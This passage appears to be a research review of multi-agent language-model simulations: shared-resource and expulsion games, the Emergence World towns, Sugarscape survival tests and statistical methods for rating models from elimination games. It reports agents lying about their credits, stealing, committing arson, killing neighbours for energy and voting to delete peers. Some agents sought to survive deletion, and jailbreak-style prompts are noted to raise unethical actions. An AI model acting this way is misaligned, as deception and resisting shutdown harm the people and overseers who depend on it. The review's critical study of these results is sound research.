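*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) studies a resource with no stock to preserve. In its main comparison, four agents decide each round whether to request one unit from a system that can serve two of them and overloads if three or more make a request. Agents score a point for requesting when there is room or holding back when there isn't, and lose a point otherwise. They can't talk to each other or vote.

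If four agents each flipped a coin to decide whether to request the resource, they would overload the system in 31.25% of rounds on average. Small models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and large ones in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents request at the same time because they see the same recent history and reason about it in similar ways. For example, if every agent concludes from two quiet rounds that this is a good time to request, together they will overload the next one.

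This does not establish that more capable models share worse, because the 43 runs varied personality instructions and sources of randomness along with model size, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge. In some runs, the program reversed 15% of the agents' decisions. Personality alone had a large effect. With three large-model agents and room for one, groups of cautious agents overloaded the system 25% of the time, and groups of optimists did so 89% of the time.

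The 72.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. A four-agent system overloads only when at least three agents make a request, so the average agent should have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent, large-model experiments in a behavioural group of 42 agents that contributed to an overload in an average of only 20.6% of rounds. If these are the same experiments, the 19 agents alone would put the group's average above 23%, even if no other member ever contributed.

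Whether a group looks reckless or ordinary can also depend on the random baseline it is compared with. With three agents and room for one, random agents who each request a third of the time make one request per round on average, which matches the capacity, and they overload the system in 25.9% of rounds. But random agents trying to earn the most points, as the prompts instruct, should request half the time, and they overload it in 50% of rounds. In an expulsion game, the designer would need a separate chance rate for each measure, such as overuse, starvation and removals.

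### When the lake cannot feed all five

There is little evidence on games that combine a shared resource with a vote on who leaves. The main source here is Rehm's study of five-agent groups on a single kind of lake. Rehm also describes a related project by Faulkner and colleagues that added elected leaders to the GovSim fishery, but each agent still chose its own catch and no vote bound any agent.

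The study has three levels of scarcity, with 40 runs at each level both with and without lawmaking. A run counts as intact if it lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves.

| | Ample lake | Tight lake | Lake too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final capacity | 100 | 65 | 56 |
| Steady yield | 50 | 32.5 | 28 |
| Yield divided by need of 7 | 7.1 | 4.6 | 4 |
| Agents the lake can support | all five | four, or five with early savings | four |
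| Intact runs without laws | 52.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Intact runs with laws | 75% | 5% | 2.5% |

The tight lake shows why the formula must include savings. Its final yield is enough for only four agents, but the lake starts larger, and the early surplus raises the average supply to exactly what five agents need. A group that saves the surplus can keep everyone, with no margin for error, but hardly any groups did.

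Lawmaking appeared to help only when food was plentiful, and even that result is tentative because it lost statistical significance after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons (p = 0.211). GPT-5.4 Mini had a perfect record on the ample lake but failed every run on the other two. Without laws, its groups always lasted eight rounds on the tight lake and seven on the smallest one. Their total catch on the tight lake works out to about 35 units a round, so the agents seem to have kept taking 7 each as the lake shrank.

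Waiting two rounds to expel anyone can raise the number of necessary expulsions from one to four. Suppose the smallest lake is full, at 56 units, and five agents take 7 units each. The remaining 21 units double to 42, and the group can sustainably take 21 of those, enough for three agents. If all five eat again, 7 units remain and double to 14, which can sustain one agent.

On the smallest lake, the agents proposed 118 laws that would have expelled named members immediately, and 91 of these would have expelled two or more. Those 91 proposals look excessive if the lake was full, since one expulsion would have been enough, but some may have been correct if it was depleted. To judge how harsh the agents were, researchers need to calculate the number of necessary expulsions from the stock at the time of each vote, not from the lake's official capacity.

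Only one of the 91 proposals passed. The agent that proposed it was among the four it expelled, and three of those four voted for it. Among the runs with ordinary majority voting on the smallest lake, only that one finished without starvation, so it counts as intact even though at most one agent was left. On the other proposals, agents that a law would have expelled voted for it 6% of the time. Those it would have spared stood to benefit but voted for it only 18% of the time, so self-interest can't fully explain the opposition.

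Early expulsions were more successful, as expected from calculations of the effect of delay. All seven runs with a first expulsion in the first three rounds ended intact, compared with one of the six where it came after the halfway point. These numbers are small, and Rehm notes that groups organised enough to act early might have survived anyway.

Rehm also gave some groups on the smallest lake a treasury of 100 units. Five agents need 7 more units a round than this lake yields, so the treasury could cover the gap for 14 rounds, longer than the whole game. Proposals to expel someone almost disappeared, and eleven runs (27.5%) ended intact, ten of them with all five agents alive. All eleven came from three of the eight models. Agents can draw on the treasury only by writing and passing a law that releases its units. The other groups either starved while the treasury still held enough to keep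 them alive or exhausted the lake first.

Given this result, a low expulsion rate shouldn't be read as kindness. Agents with a treasury had a better option than expelling anyone, while those without one mostly rejected expulsion too and then starved.

### Changing scarcity and nothing else

To measure the effect of scarcity, researchers have to run the same game at several resource levels. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) is a useful model for the design, although not for the behaviour. Seven agents compete for a resource that has room for one to six of them. Johnson repeats the experiment at every capacity, with 20 random starting points and 500 rounds each, and compares groups that differ in one feature at a time.

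One of these features was a tendency to form "tribes" of agents with similar habits. In a larger version with 15 agents, forming tribes reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 40% of the agents, but increased it by 8.9 points when there was room for 67%. Testing only one capacity would have shown a clear effect but missed its reversal. These agents differ greatly from players in an elimination game. They run on very small models that predict the next number in a sequence, they don't exchange messages, and an outside program forms the tribes for them.

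Rehm applied the same idea to votes by asking models to vote under different conditions on a single law that expels a named agent. With no extra instructions, agents accepted their own removal 4% of the time when the lake was ample, 8% when it was tight and 34% when it couldn't feed everyone. Because the law was identical each time, this is much better evidence about scarcity than a comparison between whole games, in which agents at different levels of scarcity may propose different laws and make different enemies.

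A full game could follow the constructed example, keeping seven agents and a need of 8 units while changing only the yield:

| Yield per round | Agents it supports | Expulsions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | all seven, with plenty to spare | 0 |
| 56 | all seven, exactly | 0 |
| 48 | six | 1 |
| 40 | five | 2 |
| 24 | three | 4 |

It is better to change the yield than the number of agents, because changing the number of agents also changes how many votes a bloc needs. Each model should keep the same seat, name and place in the speaking order, and the prompts should differ only in their numbers. If only the scarce version mentions a "crisis" or a "duty to the group", the wording could explain the result. In Rehm's study, one sentence moved votes on self-removal by almost 90 points.

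Deals are harder to hold constant, since hungry agents may choose different allies. Researchers can play the opening rounds once, save the game after the agents have made their pacts, and continue it from that point at each resource level. Every version then starts with the same promises and grudges, so differences in who betrays whom must come from the resource level or from the randomness of the models, which repeated runs can estimate. This method can't show whether scarcity changes which alliances form, so researchers also need complete games that start at different resource levels.

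The ballot needs an option to expel nobody. Suppose seven agents each choose at random between expelling one of the other six and expelling nobody, and an expulsion takes four votes. Somebody would be expelled in about 3.4% of rounds, so a handful of expulsions over hundreds of rounds could easily result from random voting. The chance rate would be much higher under a plurality rule.

The abundant version is the most informative about motives. With a yield of 80, nobody has to leave, but a bloc of four that expels the other three increases its members' shares from 11.4 units to 20. If such expulsions are common, the researchers can rerun the game so that an expelled agent's share disappears instead of being redistributed. Agents who were expelling others for food should then stop. If the expulsions continue, the likelier explanations are rivalry or a habit of treating any game with a vote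 as an elimination game.

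## Running long simulations in which agents can die or be expelled

In a long simulation, agents live together for days, and no rule requires anyone to leave. They must earn the resources they need to survive, they remember past favours and injuries, and they can write laws, including one that expels an agent. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a recent argument that researchers need settings like these to learn how groups of agents will behave in real workplaces. The setting can be real, as in the AI Village, where agents work on the open internet, or an invented town with its own economy. Long runs are expensive, so researchers tend to publish few of them, and it is hard to tell how much a single run reveals about the models in it.

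### Earning a living in Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where ten agents live for 15 days. The researchers work for Emergence AI, a startup that helps small businesses build AI applications, according to *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026). The company therefore has a commercial interest in drawing attention to its results.

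Each agent's energy falls constantly, and an agent with none left dies. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can get more from a recurring grant. Agents present their recent achievements, then vote on who deserves the money. They can also give each other credits or steal up to ten at a time. Agents here depend mostly on a vote for the credits they need to survive, whereas agents in GovSim take their food directly from the lake. A group could let an unpopular member die by never voting to give it the grant, without proposing to remove it.

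Each agent's memory consists of a log of events, a diary, and a list of relationships that records whom it trusts. The program summarizes all three in the prompt at every turn. A grudge can last two weeks in this simulation, compared with at most five rounds in Agent Island.

Any agent can propose a law at the town hall. A law needs the support of at least 70% of all agents, so absences count against it. The proposer's vote counts automatically, which leaves six more votes to win in a full town. A separate language model carries out the laws that pass, which can add an article to the constitution, create a tool, or remove an agent.

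### Five towns with the same rules

Four of the five worlds each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Roles, rules, starting credits, weather and news were the same in all five. The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's own post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and cover successful punches, thefts and arsons.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Share of votes in favour | New constitutional articles |
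|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 98% | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | between 55% and 85% | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | near 55% | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | between 55% and 85% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | no votes cast | 0 |

The 98% in the Claude world is the share of votes in favour, not the share of proposals that passed. The agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or 5.7 per proposal, although nine agents besides the proposer could have voted. A proposal passes automatically once it has enough support, so agents who arrived later could not affect the result, and opponents could choose not to vote. Actual agreement was probably lower than 98% but still high, because all 58 proposals together drew only about seven votes against, even though the prompt had told the agents not to vote for everything.

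The Claude world also had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent told another that it had no credits and would shut down, when the town's ledger showed that it had some. Akkil and colleagues note that one claim sent to five agents counts as five cases. The Grok world had four cases, but the Claude world lasted nearly four times as long, so their daily rates were similar. These counts are fairly reliable because the researchers checked each accusation from a model judge against the ledger and other records. In the mixed world, only 12 of the 28 deceptions the judge flagged passed this check.

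The GPT-5-mini agents discussed cooperation but did too little and starved, according to a Romanian news report, *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual*. Nobody voted on the proposals that reached the town hall. The program accepts only commands, such as those for moving, speaking or paying, and discards ordinary text, so one possible cause is that the model tended to write out plans instead of issuing the next command. Such a model would starve whatever its attitude to the others. The deaths would then be a failure of capability and not evidence about whether the model is peaceful.

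Scarcity does not fully explain the deaths in the Grok world either. One agent there held about 15 credits while announcing that it was dying, and never used them to recharge. Violence began within hours, when one agent punched another and the victim hit back. By the end of the first day, five agents had committed offences. The early violence in the Grok log is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view, reported in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, that models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities.

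Crime totals also depend on how long a world lasts. Grok's 183 crimes in about four days and Gemini's 683 in 15 days both come to roughly 46 a day. The rules encouraged some of the crimes. Agents had a need for "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to satisfy it, though it also described violence as criminal. One role's instructions included using physical confrontations. Every world had the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain why the Claude agents committed no crimes. But the totals are a poor guide to how violent the other models would be without that encouragement.

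### Two votes to remove an agent

The removal vote took place in the mixed world when five agents were left. Two of them, Flora and Mira, ran on Gemini and had committed 216 of the 237 crimes that Akkil and colleagues trace to individual agents. (The company's post counts 352 crimes in this world, so the totals are approximate.) According to the news outlet SAN, other agents proposed an Agent Removal Act that would delete both. It needed four of the five votes, so Flora and Mira could have blocked it together. Flora voted against it, but Mira voted for it and it passed. Mira called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence" in a diary entry that Emergence AI quotes.

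This expulsion looks more like punishment than a response to hunger, since the two had set fire to much of the town. The expulsion probably also explains why crime in the mixed world levelled off. The company's post links the change to the deaths of seven agents, apparently including the two worst offenders, while Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the population had begun to restrain itself.

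Mira's vote for its own removal attracted press attention, but Rehm's agents also occasionally accepted being removed, even when food was ample. One vote isn't enough to estimate how often a Gemini agent would vote to remove itself.

Emergence AI released Emergence World 2 on 15 September 2026. Barkley reports that the company ran seven worlds for 16 days and exposed them to phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" one of their peers. Some agents also looked for ways to survive deletion when they believed humans might end the experiment. Barkley does not give the vote tally or say what the target had done, so the account shows that misinformed agents can expel a peer, but not how readily they do so. To find out whether the false information changed the vote, researchers would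 have to run a matching world without it.

The second experiment is close to a repeat. A Bulgarian news report, *Нова притеснителна симулация*, states that the all-Grok world was again the only one to end early, because its agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy on the fourth day. A second collapse at the same point strengthens the evidence that Grok does badly in this kind of town, but doesn't show that it would do badly in a town with different rules.

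### Smaller tests of killing and sharing

Agents can also kill without a vote, which is much cheaper to study. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) adapted Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures competing for food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy per step when it moves and 1 when it stays put, and it dies when it has none left. Agents can gather energy, share it, use 150 units to reproduce, or attack a neighbour, which kills the neighbour and gives the attacker its energy. The prompt describes the world and the possible actions but sets no goal.

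In the harshest test, two agents start next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. If both stay still, both die after 20 steps. An agent that kills the other immediately can last about 40 steps, while sharing only moves energy from one to the other. Masumori and Ikegami tested eight models and repeated the trials with a prompt that called the situation a game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt | Trials with sharing |
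|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The sharing column shows results for the original prompt. Every figure is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o's drop from five attacks to one could still be due to chance (p = 0.08 on an exact test). Masumori and Ikegami attribute attack rates above 80% to "the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that level, and the newer GPT-4.1 never attacked.

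The label "game" was followed by fewer attacks in two of the three models that attacked at all. This runs against the suspicion of Olson and colleagues that models set ordinary norms aside when they recognise a game. Perhaps GPT-4o associates games with fair play, or perhaps the label made survival seem less important, but six trials are too few to settle this.

*Survival Games* (2025) places two humans and a robot run by a language model in a world where food is scarce, and measures hoarding, deception, theft and similar behaviour. DeepSeek's models frequently hoarded food, while OpenAI's showed restraint. Prompts designed to get around safety training made unethical actions more common even in OpenAI's models, and prompts encouraging cooperation made them rarer. The difference between the two companies' models may therefore not hold under other instructions.

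### From one world to a model

Agents in the same world share an economy, so their fates are not independent. A theft can leave the victim unable to recharge, a punch can provoke another, and one vote can delete two agents at once. All ten Claude agents survived and all ten Grok agents died. This would be very strong evidence of a difference between the models if each agent's fate were independent, because ten deaths among twenty agents would all fall in one world by chance only about once in 92,000 tries. But if every world had a 50% chance of collapsing completely, whatever its model, two worlds would have opposite fates half of the time.

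An early accident can therefore be mistaken for a trait of the model. If the first punch in the Grok world were a fluke, and any model would have hit back, the retaliation would still spread through the town and into every agent's memory, and each later crime would look like more evidence about Grok.

The mixed world has the same problem. Emergence AI claims that Claude agents, which were peaceful on their own, adopted intimidation and theft there, and infers that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. According to the log, only one Claude agent, Kade, committed any offences in the mixed world. It committed three in 4,122 actions, all against Flora, which had burned down Kade's home twice. Nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude world, so the same tendency to retaliate could explain Kade's behaviour in both worlds. Even if Kade had offended at the same rate in the Claude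 world, it would have had a 26% chance of committing no offences in its 1,826 actions there, although the nine other agents in that world committed none either.

Grok agents, by contrast, committed far fewer offences in the mixed world, at 0.4% of their actions compared with 4.6% in their own world. Akkil and colleagues credit the influence of a "low-violation majority", but elsewhere they describe the same population as a "high-violation majority". If either description can be used, the majority's influence could explain almost any result. Only one model held each role in the mixed world, so the effects of role and model are also hard to separate. Gemini's third agent committed only three offences, even though its role called for physical confrontations.

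The remedy is to treat each simulated world as a single unit of analysis and run more worlds. Suppose researchers run the same number of worlds with each of two models, and every world with one model survives while every world with the other collapses. The table gives the probability of this split if the model made no difference and the same outcomes were assigned to the worlds at random.

| Worlds per model | Probability of a clean split by chance |
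|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 4 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.8% |

Four worlds per model are thus the minimum for comparing two models at the usual 5% threshold. Comparing four models with one another involves six pairs, and correcting for the six comparisons raises the minimum to five worlds per model. Less extreme differences require far more. If one model's worlds survive 80% of the time and another's 40%, researchers need more than 20 worlds per model for a good chance of detecting the difference.

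Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration "several times" with consistent overall behaviour, but they do not give the number of runs. They caution against using the results to rank models. If they ran each configuration at least five times, and every Claude world survived while every Grok world collapsed, they already have good evidence of a difference between those two models under these rules. Publishing the number of runs and the outcome of each would take very little work.

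More runs alone would not show how much the outcome depends on the starting state. A reasonable design would use five starting states, each with different role assignments and a different order of play, and run every model twice from each. Comparing the two runs from the same start would show how much the outcome varies by chance. Names, credits, weather and news should be identical across models, so the news should be a recording rather than a live feed. In mixed worlds, the models should also swap roles between runs.

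Researchers could test the role of chance directly by restarting the Grok simulation from two more points. Continuing it ten times from just before the first punch would show how often violence breaks out. They could also restart it just after the punch, with Claude taking over all ten roles and their memories. If Claude's agents usually calmed things down and Grok's usually escalated from that same point, the difference would come from the models rather than from who happened to throw the first punch.

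Running four models from five starts, twice each, would take 40 worlds. According to the Bulgarian report, Emergence World 2 used nearly 50 billion tokens, or about 7 billion per world, so 40 worlds would use close to 300 billion. Stopping after a week would save about half of that, and Akkil and colleagues believe the outcomes are essentially fixed by then. But a one-week run would have missed the vote on Flora and Mira, who were still setting fires in the second week.

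## Rating models from game results

Elimination games are much cheaper to run than simulated towns, so researchers can run enough of them to compare models statistically. The SOCIALGYM tournament, in which He and colleagues ran 4,588 games, cost about $170 in API fees plus time on their own hardware. Researchers then have to turn the record of who played and who won into a skill score for each model that doesn't depend on luck in which opponents, seats or roles it was given.

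### Who plays whom

Raw win rates can be very misleading because they depend on the strength of a model's opponents. Suppose two models are equally skilled, but one only plays opponents rated 100 points lower on the chess Elo scale and the other only plays opponents rated 100 points higher. The first should win 64% of its games and the second 36%.

He and colleagues deal with this by having each of their ten models play every game in every role against the other nine. In two-player games, each pair of models meets six times. In hidden-role games, one model fills every seat on a team, and the two models in each pair play each side equally often. Each elimination game has six different models. Survivor has 90 games, so each model plays 54 and meets each of the others in about 30. The program shuffles the seats before every game.

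Balancing roles matters because the two sides of a hidden-role game rarely have equal chances. In *MINDGAMES* (2026), models won more often as the Mafia in Secret Mafia, but won about equally often in either role in the word game Codenames. A model that played the Mafia more often would seem better than it is. Players in an open elimination game all have the same role, so the designer only has to balance seats, names and opponents.

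A full schedule requires many more matches as the number of models grows. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needed 147,015 matches instead of 384,200 to rate 39 models across ten games. The program assigns every pair a fixed number of matches and updates the ratings as results come in. Once the results show with more than 95% confidence which of two models is better, it reduces the number of matches that pair still has to play. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other still played nearly their full allocation, while those at least 500 points apart played about 15% of it.

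In a test on a completed chess tournament, this method found the correct top five in every run using 24% of the games. Dividing the same number of games equally among all pairs found the correct top five in 54.5% of runs. However, none of the ten games involves voting players out, and a seven-player game can't be limited to a match between two chosen models. The nearest equivalent would be to put closely matched models in the same game more often.

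The schedule also needs a rule for failed moves. If a request to a model's server fails, He and colleagues retry it and replay the game, but an unreadable reply counts against the model that wrote it. Of about 156,000 replies, the program could use 94.9% as written. Excluding the card-trading game, error rates ranged from 0.05% to 5.9% across models. Penalising these errors seems fair, since an agent that can't cast a vote is a poor player, but the rating then partly measures how well a model follows a format. Publishing each model's error rate next to its rating lets readers judge how much this affects the rating.

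Murphy analyses only completed Agent Island games with a readable final winner, and removed some models from the pool because they were unreliable, expensive or persistently weak. As a result, the number of games per model ranges from 1 to 289. If one model caused more failed games than others, excluding those games could inflate its rating.

### Two players: the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a positive skill number. If A has skill *a* and B has skill *b*, the probability that A beats B is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A player with three times its opponent's skill should therefore win three games out of four.

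To find the skills, a program can:

1. give every model the same skill;
2. calculate how many games each model should have won against the opponents it met;
3. raise the skill of models that won more than this, lower the skill of those that won fewer, and repeat until the predicted and actual totals match.

Because the second step uses each model's actual opponents, a win over a strong model counts for more than a win over a weak one. This corrects for an uneven schedule if the formula describes the game well. A balanced schedule is still useful in case it doesn't.

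Researchers usually convert the skills to the Elo scale by multiplying their base-10 logarithms by 400 and adding a constant. A 400-point lead then means odds of ten to one. Over SOCIALGYM's 18 competitive games, GPT-5-mini is rated 1122 and Qwen3-1.7B, the lowest-rated model, is rated 922. With a 200-point lead, GPT-5-mini should win about 76% of comparisons between the two.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so He and colleagues also ran games with a scripted player that chose legal moves at random, as a baseline. In the two elimination games, the median model rated 121 points above this player, which corresponds to winning two out of three comparisons.

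Bradley–Terry suits duels and games between two teams. To use it for a six-player game, He and colleagues split the result into 15 pairwise comparisons, with equal scores counting as half a win for each player. This lets them use one method for every kind of game, but a single Survivor game counts 15 times and a duel only once. The two elimination games make up 6% of the competitive episodes but supply about 19% of the comparisons. Plomecka and colleagues avoid this kind of imbalance by giving every game the same total weight.

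Splitting games into pairs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. He and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals by resampling the comparisons as if they were independent, but one successful speech in a Survivor game can change several of that game's 15 comparisons. The intervals for elimination games are therefore probably too narrow, and resampling whole games would be safer. Plomecka and colleagues made a related mistake in their scheduler, which counted each four-player team game as four results. Its uncertainty estimates shrank too quickly in the two team games, so the reported saving of 61.7% is too high. They put the corrected figure at no less than 53.3%.

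### Many players: the Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two players to a whole table. A player's chance of winning is its skill divided by the sum of all the skills at the table.

In Agent Island, GPT-5.5 has an estimated skill of 5.64 and GPT-5.2 has 3.10. If they played against five models that each had a skill of 1, the seven skills would total 13.74, so GPT-5.5 should win 41% of the time, GPT-5.2 23%, and each of the others 7%.

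The two skills also imply a head-to-head win rate for GPT-5.5 of 5.64/(5.64 + 3.10), or 0.645. Murphy reports 0.644 because he calculates the rate for each of many plausible pairs of skills and then averages the results. Agent Island has no two-player games, so the rate means that when both models play in the same game and one of them wins, the winner should be GPT-5.5 about 64% of the time. The gap between the two skills is about 104 points on the Elo scale.

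Plackett–Luce can also model a full finishing order. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compares this to drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. The first draw picks the winner, the second picks the runner-up, and so on. In each draw, a player's chance is its skill divided by the total skill of the players not yet drawn. If three players have skills of 3, 2 and 1, the probability that they finish in that order is 3/6 × 2/3, or one third.

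TrueSkill, which both MINDGAMES and lechmazur's Elimination Game use, is another option for games with more than two players. It stores each player's skill as a mean and a variance and updates both after new results (*SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, 2025), which is convenient for a public leaderboard that keeps adding models. For a finished set of games, fitting all the results together is usually better. He and colleagues did this partly because the ratings then don't depend on the order in which the program processes the games.

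### Agent Island's ranking

The ranking Murphy published in May 2026 covers 49 models and 999 games. With seven players at each table, the chance rate of winning is one in seven, or 14.3%. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, where chance alone would give about 22. This selection shows the top ten and six models from further down:

| Rank | Model | Skill | 95% interval | Wins / games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
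| 1 | GPT-5.5 | 5.64 | 3.73–7.97 | 68 / 152 | 45% |
| 2 | GPT-5.2 | 3.10 | 2.07–4.57 | 77 / 249 | 31% |
| 3 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 2.86 | 1.84–4.21 | 69 / 246 | 28% |
| 4 | GPT-5.4 | 2.52 | 1.69–3.60 | 68 / 254 | 27% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.07 | 1.38–3.05 | 58 / 268 | 22% |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.88 | 1.25–2.78 | 56 / 270 | 21% |
| 7 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.82 | 0.37–4.67 | 2 / 5 | 40% |
| 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.77 | 1.11–2.76 | 35 / 193 | 18% |
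| 9 | GLM-5.1 | 1.69 | 1.09–2.55 | 49 / 259 | 19% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.64 | 1.07–2.37 | 52 / 274 | 19% |
| 14 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.13 | 0.72–1.72 | 37 / 275 | 13% |
| 18 | Grok 4.20 | 0.98 | 0.61–1.48 | 32 / 278 | 12% |
| 20 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.02–3.35 | 0 / 1 | 0% |
| 23 | Kimi K2.5 | 0.81 | 0.45–1.33 | 21 / 199 | 11% |
| 42 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.26 | 0.05–0.65 | 2 / 52 | 4% |
| 49 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.14 | 0.00–0.50 | 0 / 32 | 0% |

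GPT-5.5's first place is secure. Murphy's results imply a 99.8% probability that it is more skilled than GPT-5.2, and the 95% interval for the difference between them runs from 0.85 to 4.61. The two models' individual intervals overlap, but overlap is a poor test of whether two models differ.

The order of second and third place is much less certain. The probability that GPT-5.2 is better than GPT-5.3 Codex is only about 66%. If the true gap matches the estimate, separating them at the usual 95% level would take roughly twenty times as many games.

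Ranks based on only a few games mean very little. Murphy's method assumes that each model has an average skill of 1, then adjusts that estimate based on its results. GPT-5.4 Pro lost its only game, so its rating has barely changed, and it ranks above 29 models with far more evidence behind their ratings. GPT-5.2 Pro ranks seventh after only five games. Requiring a minimum number of games would keep such models off the list.

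DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks above GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 despite winning slightly less often, because the ratings correct for opponent strength and it played against stronger opponents.

Murphy's ranking also reflects only one point in time. It omits four of the models that Plomecka and colleagues rate above GPT-5.5 in their own ten games.

### How noisy elimination games are

The winner changed in 73% of He and colleagues' Survivor replays, so a single game is very weak evidence about who is better.

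A game can still measure skill even if replaying it often changes the winner, because frequent changes are normal with many players, even when one is clearly the strongest. In Agent Island, GPT-5.5 wins 45% of its games. If the other six players shared the remaining wins equally, replaying one of its games would change the winner 75% of the time.

Split-half reliability is a better test of a ranking. He et al. divide the games at random into two halves, rate the models separately on each half and measure how well the two rankings agree. They then adjust the result upwards, because the full data should give a more reliable ranking than half of it. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The two elimination games together reach 0.55, compared with 0.94 for the six hidden-role games.

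Much of this difference comes from the number of games, since the tournament has 240 elimination games and 1,620 hidden-role games. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that a ranking with reliability *r* would have a reliability of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) with *k* times as much data. By this formula, the hidden-role ranking would have a reliability of about 0.70 with only 240 games, and the elimination ranking would need about 1,800 games to reach 0.90.

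The models' ratings are also close together. GPT-5-mini leads the elimination games with a rating of 1110, 97 points ahead of GPT-4o in second place. The second- through eighth-place models are all within 34 points, which corresponds to a 55–45 split at most, and their order can easily change from one half of the data to the other. These games can identify the best of the ten models, but not the order of those in the middle.

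Dead Last is probably the noisier of the two. When He and colleagues resampled the results of each game, the Dead Last ranking had a typical correlation of 0.66 with the original, while each of the other 17 competitive games reached at least 0.90. The scoring may explain this, because if everybody scores zero when the finalists fail to agree on a split, those games produce 15 ties and don't help rank the players. Survivor passed this resampling check, but the check is easier to pass than the split-half test because each resample reuses the original data.

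### What a winner-only score discards

Agent Island's ratings are based only on who won each game. Murphy acknowledges that this makes skills slower to estimate, and notes that the same statistical framework could also reward other finishing places.

With seven equally skilled players, a full finishing order contains about as much information about skill as five games in which only the winner is recorded. If that held for Agent Island, the full finishing orders from its 999 games would give as much information as the winners of more than 5,000 games, and the intervals would be less than half as wide. The published logs include every elimination, so anyone could try this without running a new game.

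However, the calculation assumes that one skill explains every place in the finishing order. That may not hold in an elimination game, where players have reasons to remove strong rivals early and keep harmless ones. The full order would then underrate players who are hard to beat when they survive. Some of the order may also reflect risks that agents took to try to win.

One solution is to calculate two ratings for each model. The first would treat each elimination vote as a random draw in which the players who are easiest to remove are the most likely to be picked. The second would apply Bradley–Terry to the two finalists, with the jury's choice as the result. If the two ratings ranked the models similarly, combining them would be reasonable. If they didn't, the difference would show which models survive without being able to persuade a jury.

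### When skill depends on who else is playing

Both rating models assume that a player's skill is the same at every table. Under this assumption, adding a strong opponent lowers the other players' chances of winning but doesn't change the ratio between any two of those chances. GPT-5.5 should win 1.8 times as often as GPT-5.2 when they play together, whoever the other five players are.

Jurors prefer finalists made by their own company, so a model's chance of winning depends partly on which companies made the other models in the game. Murphy says that this calls his scoring method into question.

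He and colleagues tested the assumption in a different way and found that it largely held. They sorted each model's opponents into stronger, similar and weaker groups, and compared its actual win rate in each group with the rate its Elo rating predicts. The two rates were within 2 percentage points of each other in 21 of 25 cases. They also recalculated each model's rating separately against the top three, middle four and bottom three models, and the ratings changed by an average of 8 Elo points.

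These findings are compatible because the opponent check groups the other models by strength, not by developer, so a preference for one company's models could cancel out within a group. The check also covers all 18 competitive games, most of which have no jury whose favouritism could decide the winner. He and colleagues don't report the check for Survivor alone, where a similar bias would be most likely to appear.

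The bias also has a fairly small effect on any one game. If five jurors would otherwise vote by coin toss, and one becomes 8 percentage points more likely to vote for a particular finalist, the average bias Murphy found, that finalist's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 53%. With three such jurors, it rises to 59%. An effect of this size could be real but hard to see in an average over many games.

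Jurors' favoritism toward models from their own company could still distort comparisons between companies. OpenAI's models filled 21% of the seats in Agent Island, so an OpenAI finalist could expect roughly one juror from its own company, while a finalist from a company with only one or two models in the pool would usually have none. This may have raised the ratings of OpenAI's models slightly, but it is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, since OpenAI made both. Researchers could measure the distortion by adding the number of same-company jurors to the rating formula and checking which models change rank.

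## Measuring alliances, promises and votes

A rating shows how often a model wins but not how, so two models with the same rating may keep their promises at very different rates. Researchers measure promise-keeping by comparing what agents say before a vote with how they then vote. They need clear rules for what counts as a promise, and an estimate of how often an agent that votes at random would appear to keep one.

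### From speeches to votes

The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the promises. For each speech, record the speaker, the round, and any alliance declaration (a statement that the speaker is allied with a named player) or vote call (a statement asking others to vote for a named target).
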